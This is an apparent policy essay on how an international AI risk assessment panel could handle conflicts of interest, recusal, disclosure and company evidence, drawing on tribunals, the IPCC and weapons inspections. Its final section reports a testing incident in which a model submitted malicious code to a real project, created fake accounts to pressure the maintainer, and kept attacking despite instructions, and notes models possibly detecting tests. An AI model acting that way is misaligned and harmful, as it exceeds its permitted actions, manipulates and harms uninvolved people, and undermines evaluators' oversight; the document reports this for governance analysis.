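The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had much longer to work out its rules. Its member governments, meeting in plenary, set its rules of procedure, including its conflict-of-interest policy. Experts disclose their interests to the IPCC, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures. Someone other than the expert therefore decides whether an interest matters, which the UN resolution on AI does not provide for. But because the disclosures are confidential, the public has to trust the committee, much as it has to trust the judges of the International Court when a party objects to one of them by confidential letter.

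The climate panel's 2011 policy also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strongly held view. It treats a financial or professional stake as a possible conflict, and handles strong views by choosing teams of authors who hold different ones. Under that approach, Barral's job would need a review, while Bengio's published warnings would be a reason to put someone more sceptical on his team.

Other scientific bodies publish more about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues cite the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization, which discloses interests before meetings and reports. They recommend itemized public declarations, a standing committee and recusal rules for the AI panel.

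Governments have far more control over the climate panel's text than over the AI panel's. They help to set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, although the experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Tucker and colleagues consider this approval the most serious problem for the climate panel's independence. But a government that has agreed to every line of a summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards, an advantage the founders of the Permanent Court would have recognized.

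Line-by-line approval would probably suit AI badly. A climate assessment takes six or seven years, but a report on AI can be out of date within months. Oweke notes that approval of climate assessments has become harder as the subject has become more political. The procedure would also give the United States and China, whose companies build almost all the leading models, a say over each sentence about those companies. The United States voted against the AI panel's membership, and if approval needed consensus, it could block a summary as it blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body.

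### Advisers to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a separate series that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, gives states a smaller role. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated one representative to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than a hundred experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. Bengio, who chairs the report, writes in its list of contributors that the advisers "provided technical feedback only".

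| Body | Governments' part in choosing people | Governments' part in the text |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | The General Assembly appoints all the members from the Secretary-General's list | None |
| Climate panel | They appoint its leadership | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| International AI Safety Report | Each nominates one adviser | Their advisers comment but cannot block anything |

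The safety report's arrangement is the closest of the three to party appointment, because each government picks its own nominee. It is less troubling because the nominee, unlike a party-appointed arbitrator, has no vote. A government can make sure the authors hear its arguments, but the authors can still reject them. Ensuring that a party's arguments are heard is much of what Elihu Lauterpacht thought a judge ad hoc should do.

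The weakness is that more depends on the chair and the authors, whom governments do not appoint. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the same person leads or co-leads the two most prominent international assessments of AI risk. If the assessments agree, that does not amount to two fully independent opinions.

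## Which tribunal rules would work in an AI risk assessment body

A court or arbitral tribunal usually hears two sides and settles a legal question, such as whether a ship's detention broke a treaty. An AI risk assessment body's findings may matter to dozens of governments and several companies, whose interests do not divide into two sides. The body usually has to estimate how likely some harm is, and it may be years before anyone can check the estimate. Few people understand the most capable systems without having worked for, advised or taken money from a company that builds them.

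The stakes can still come close to those of a lawsuit. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. If an international body's findings could trigger orders like that, companies would probably fight over its membership much as parties fight over arbitrators.

The drafters of tribunal rules had nothing like an AI risk assessment body in mind, and nobody seems to have tested the rules in one. A rule's success in court therefore matters less than why it worked and whether the same conditions hold for a panel of scientists.

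### A seat for each interested state

Judges ad hoc do limited damage at the International Court because a case has two sides, each side adds at most one vote, and most of the judges are tied to neither. In a risk body, it is hard to say which states would get a seat. Almost every country uses AI and could suffer from its misuse, while only a few host the companies that build the leading models. The Court treats parties with the same interest as one, but states' interests in AI risk change with the topic. The United States and China might agree that a general warning about training methods is exaggerated, yet disagree about whose models are dangerous.

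The 1920 argument that governments trust a body more when one of their own people sits on it is still somewhat persuasive. But there is little evidence that having a seat makes a government more likely to accept the body's decisions. Russia, for example, withdrew from the case about the Ukrainian ships even though it had appointed one of the arbitrators.

The harm partisan members could do depends on how the body combines its members' views. Suppose seven neutral experts put the chance of a serious accident at 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 10 per cent. The body could report the mean of these estimates or the median, which is the middle one.

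| Members | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Seven neutral experts | 5% | 5.6% |
| The seven, plus one at 0 and one at 60 | 5% | 11% |
| The seven, plus four at 0 | 3% | 3.5% |
| The seven, plus four at 60 | 8% | 25.4% |

Adding one member at each extreme doesn't change the median, just as two opposed judges ad hoc don't change the majority. The mean nearly doubles, because 60 is much further from the other estimates than 0 is. Members who all lean the same way can move the median. Every two members added at zero shift it one place down the ordered list of neutral estimates. The first two leave it at 5, because two neutral experts gave that estimate, but the next two lower it to 3. Eight members at zero outnumber the neutral experts, so the median falls to zero.

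Governments with large AI industries might well lean the same way on many questions, so seats for them would look more like the four zeros than the opposed pair. Using the median does not correct for a shared leaning, but it does remove a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the member who said 60 per cent believes the risk is 20 per cent. Saying 60 instead of 20 raises the mean from 6.6 to 11 per cent, but the median is 5 per cent either way.

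The median can also hide useful information, because the member at 60 may have seen something the others have not. The body should therefore publish all the estimates, with reasons. It should also collect them before members discuss the question, since a persuasive partisan can move neutral colleagues. Much of a scientific report is prose, which can't be settled by taking a median, so a member who wants to play down a risk can still argue for softer wording.

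Non-voting advisers, like those to the International AI Safety Report, would let governments make their arguments without the body having to decide who deserves a seat or hope that partisan members would balance each other out.

### Keeping nationals out

ICSID tribunals and WTO panels normally exclude nationals of the states in a dispute. This works if there are plenty of qualified people from elsewhere and if nationality is a fair guide to a person's interests, but neither seems true of AI.

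Excluding Americans and Chinese from the UN panel would remove two American university researchers and two Chinese members, but keep all four members who work for American technology companies. One of the Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A rule about company ties would apply to him and the four company employees, but not to the two Americans.

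The argument for excluding nationals is stronger if the worry is pressure from a government, which can more easily threaten a citizen's job, passport or family than a foreigner's. Even then, an official post is a better sign of exposure to that pressure than nationality. A risk body could bar serving officials, as the International Court does, and decide case by case about government advisers such as Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo who chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. A complete ban on advisers would go too far, because governments seek advice from the people who know most about AI.

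### Published dissent

The International Court of Justice publishes how each judge voted, so outsiders can count how often judges favour their own states. Unlike those judges, most members of the UN's AI panel depend on an outside employer. A company researcher who dissents by name from a finding the company likes may be penalised for it, so named votes could make such members less candid.

Under WTO dispute rules, individual opinions in a panel or Appellate Body report must be anonymous. Readers learn that somebody disagreed and why, but governments cannot easily punish that person. A risk body could also publish competing estimates and arguments anonymously.

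Anonymity would also hide any pattern like the one Albert Jan van den Berg found in arbitrators' dissents. An outside statistician could keep the names and report, after each term, whether members with company ties gave lower estimates than the rest. In a body of forty with only a few company researchers, the comparison would have to combine estimates from several reports, or readers could guess who gave which estimate.

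Companies might also quote one dissenter against the panel's other thirty-nine members. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to define in advance how much agreement counts as a consensus, and to explain how it handles minority positions. Readers could then see that only one member disagreed. Leaving the disagreement out is riskier than publishing it, because a member who feels ignored can talk to a journalist.

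### Disclosure that continues, and waiting periods

In the case about the Ukrainian ships, the arbitrators promised to report promptly any new circumstance likely to raise justifiable doubts about them. The two states confirmed that they had no objection based on what they already knew, according to the terms quoted by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. A risk body could use both commitments. A member might receive a grant or a job offer halfway through a report, and a company should not be able to hold back a fact it already knows and object only when it dislikes a draft.

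Arbitrators' disclosures are useful largely because the opposing party has a motive to read them and lawyers to follow them up. A scientific panel has no opposing party, so a committee or the public has to read its members' disclosures. Publishing them is cheaper than using a committee and harder for interested parties to capture. But it may put off good candidates, particularly unpaid ones, so the body could publish financial amounts in broad bands and keep details about relatives confidential.

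The form also has to contain precise questions. When Rüdiger Wolfrum joined the tribunal, he disclosed that two of the lawyers had contributed to an encyclopedia he edited. He did not disclose his later vote on Ukraine. An AI expert asked only about "conflicts of interest" might likewise list a consultancy but leave out free computing time, early access to an unreleased model or a signature on an open letter.

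Waiting periods are harder to transfer. A lawyer's knowledge stays fairly current over the three years that the International Court asks for between pleading there and sitting as a judge ad hoc, but a researcher who left an AI company three years ago has probably never worked on the models that the body is assessing. Wolfrum observed in his disclosure that the group of specialists in his own field "is limited", and the group of people who have trained the largest AI models must be even smaller.

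Dates of employment can also fail to reveal a financial interest. The panel's short biography of Wang mentions the founding of Alibaba Cloud and his role as director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since July 2023, but not whether he owns Alibaba shares. If a founder owns shares in the company, they probably matter more than the date of departure.

A narrower rule would lose less expertise. Members would sell their shares in AI companies before appointment and take no part in passages about a former employer for two years. They would also wait a year after leaving the body before joining a company it had assessed, since the prospect of a job can bias people as much as a past one. Former employees could still judge their old company's methods too favourably or its competitors too harshly. Some researchers would refuse to sell their shares, but they could give evidence to the body without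 joining it.

### Experts who have signed public statements

Many experts on AI risk have already said publicly how serious they think it is, including both co-chairs of the UN panel, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio. At a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, the month applications to the panel opened, Ressa announced an appeal for international limits on AI, according to a press release by the campaign Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, the French version of the appeal, warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that people will find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control. It urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Ressa and Bengio both signed the appeal, but none of the other thirty-eight panel members appears in the campaign's *Individual Signatories*.

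Bengio had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023. It calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Christopher Greenwood distinguishes hostility to a party from prejudgment of a question. There is little sign of hostility here, since neither text condemns a particular company. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, and Anthropic's chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the call for red lines. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether someone favors or opposes a particular company.

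Prejudgment is a more serious concern. The Daily Beast reported that Bengio, commenting on a public statement about superintelligence, wrote that leading systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". That is close to a question the panel has to assess. If a judge said something similar about a pending case, the losing side would have good reason to object.

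But while a judge should not decide before hearing the parties, a good scientist has usually read much of the evidence and reached some conclusion before joining a panel. A rule excluding scientists who signed public warnings about a danger would also be unfair if it kept those who have publicly dismissed the danger.

Signing an appeal differs from publishing a paper, though, because a signatory joins a campaign and can find it embarrassing to back down, whereas a paper gives reasons that can be corrected later. It also matters that the two signatories lead the panel, because chairs influence which topics get attention and when a discussion ends. The climate panel's approach seems right here, so a sceptic should help lead the drafting wherever the co-chairs have taken a public position.

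Members could also stop signing public appeals on questions the panel is studying while they serve. A scientist who believes a disaster is near might find this rule intolerable, but could still publish the evidence.

### Who decides on recusal

Letting experts decide whether to recuse themselves is quick, and it works when a conflict is obvious. For example, someone who used to run a company's safety tests can leave the room when the body discusses those tests. Self-recusal works badly in doubtful cases, because most people think they can be fair.

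Fellow members of an AI panel would know the science, but they may be as reluctant to remove a colleague as judges and arbitrators are. Members with research grants from companies might hesitate to exclude someone who receives a salary from one.

An outside committee would avoid this problem. It might consist of a retired judge, a specialist in research ethics and a statistician, none of them with money in AI. They would have to decide within 30 days and publish their reasons. The UN Secretary-General should not appoint them, because he also proposes the panel's members and would in effect be reviewing his own choices. The president of the International Court, who has a similar role under the EU–Canada investment agreement, could perhaps appoint them instead.

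Outsiders might miss a technical connection, for example that a finding about one training method affects every company that uses it. They also might not remove many more people than colleagues would, since challenges succeed at similar rates at ICSID and the London Court of International Arbitration. The main gain would be published reasons from people with no stake in the decision, which the International Court usually does not provide.

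A risk body's one real advantage over a tribunal is that an expert can sit out a single chapter or even a paragraph, while an arbitrator has to leave the whole case. Because partial recusal disrupts the work so little, the body can use the justifiable doubts test and does not need ICSID's "manifest lack" test. Partial recusal does not work for findings about the whole industry, since members with company ties would have to sit out most of the report. For those findings, the body would have to print the members' interests next to the text and rely on the other members.

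Any interested company or government could also overwhelm the committee with objections. The body could accept objections only within 30 days of a published disclosure or of a new fact emerging, and require objectors to declare their own interests.

### Objecting to a named inspector

Weapons inspectors work under a much blunter rule, because a government can refuse one without giving a reason.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it sends a government each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the government has 30 days to accept or reject the inspector. If the government objects, then or later, the agency proposes someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's director general can take the matter to its governing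 board.

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts tighter limits on a state's right to object to inspectors. An inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list of names. The state can object to an accepted inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. A refused inspector can still work in other countries.

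These rules depend on one trained inspector being able to replace another. That is only partly true even for nuclear inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for the country. The director general, Rafael Grossi, protested strongly, but the agreement allowed Iran to object to inspectors.

In a risk body, the same right would let a government or company exclude whichever expert understood its models best. The right would make more sense for access to a company's premises and secrets. A company could refuse to let a named expert, such as a competitor's former employee, inspect its unreleased model, but that expert would remain a member and could discuss whatever the other inspectors reported. As in the chemical weapons rules, the company would lose the right once it received notice of an inspection.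 The body could also publish every refusal, so that a company that kept turning away specialists would have to explain why.

### Replacing a member

Unclear rules on replacement caused a long delay for the tribunal in the case of the Ukrainian ships. One empty seat would disrupt an AI panel less, since a body of forty can keep working with thirty-nine. But the missing member may be the only one who knows how to test a model for hacking skills. If the General Assembly had to vote again to fill the seat, governments could also reopen the argument about the whole panel.

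The appointing body could choose two or three reserves for each field when it chooses the members. The UN had far more applicants than seats, so finding reserves should not be difficult. If everyone knew who came next, a company might challenge a member just to bring in a friendlier reserve. Drawing lots among the reserves in the same field would prevent the company from knowing who the replacement would be. Reserves may change jobs before they are needed, so they, like members, would have to keep their disclosures up to date.

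Replacing a member does not remove that member's influence on the draft, a problem the tribunal in *Croatia v. Slovenia* also faced. A scientific panel could ask two members who did not work on the affected chapter to check it against the evidence.

### Evidence from interested parties

Companies know things about their models that no outsider does, so a body that excludes their employees still needs to hear from the companies. An incident in July 2026 shows how this can work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models can hack. During the tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October.

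Anthropic, which had built the model, might have preferred to blame the test, and AISI, which had designed the test, might have preferred to blame the model. AISI acknowledged in its *Incident Report* that it runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), some of the tasks also contained mistakes, because the instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution.

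Anthropic and AISI agreed on much of what had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give AISI's account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

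The two organisations disagreed about why Anthropic's newer models attack less. Anthropic suggested that better training might have contributed, XenoSpectrum reports. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or had become better at noticing a test. They pointed out that they lacked detailed information about the training, which only Anthropic had. Because Anthropic knew the most about this question and had the most to gain from the answer, there is good reason to hear its evidence without letting it decide.

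The arrangement had sensible safeguards. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. AISI also agreed to give the transcripts to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to review separately. But the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent studies would have provided.

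AISI's study also depended on Anthropic in a way that no recusal rule would cover. Its researchers used Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to run the simulations and classify the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the models being tested. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, which were unflattering to several Anthropic models, including Opus 5, but readers can consider the possibility only because the researchers described their method. A risk body should disclose its tools as well as its members' jobs, and check a sample of the results by hand or with another company's model.

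The terms on which a company gives evidence matter just as much. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its own models. The review disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor points in response to its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed another one, the public might never have heard of it. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

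METR has already obtained better terms for its investigation of several other incidents involving Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, so Anthropic can still end the investigation before METR thinks it is complete. A risk body should decide for itself when it has seen enough. The company being assessed could correct factual errors and ask an outside official to keep real trade secrets out of the report, but it should not be able to veto publication.
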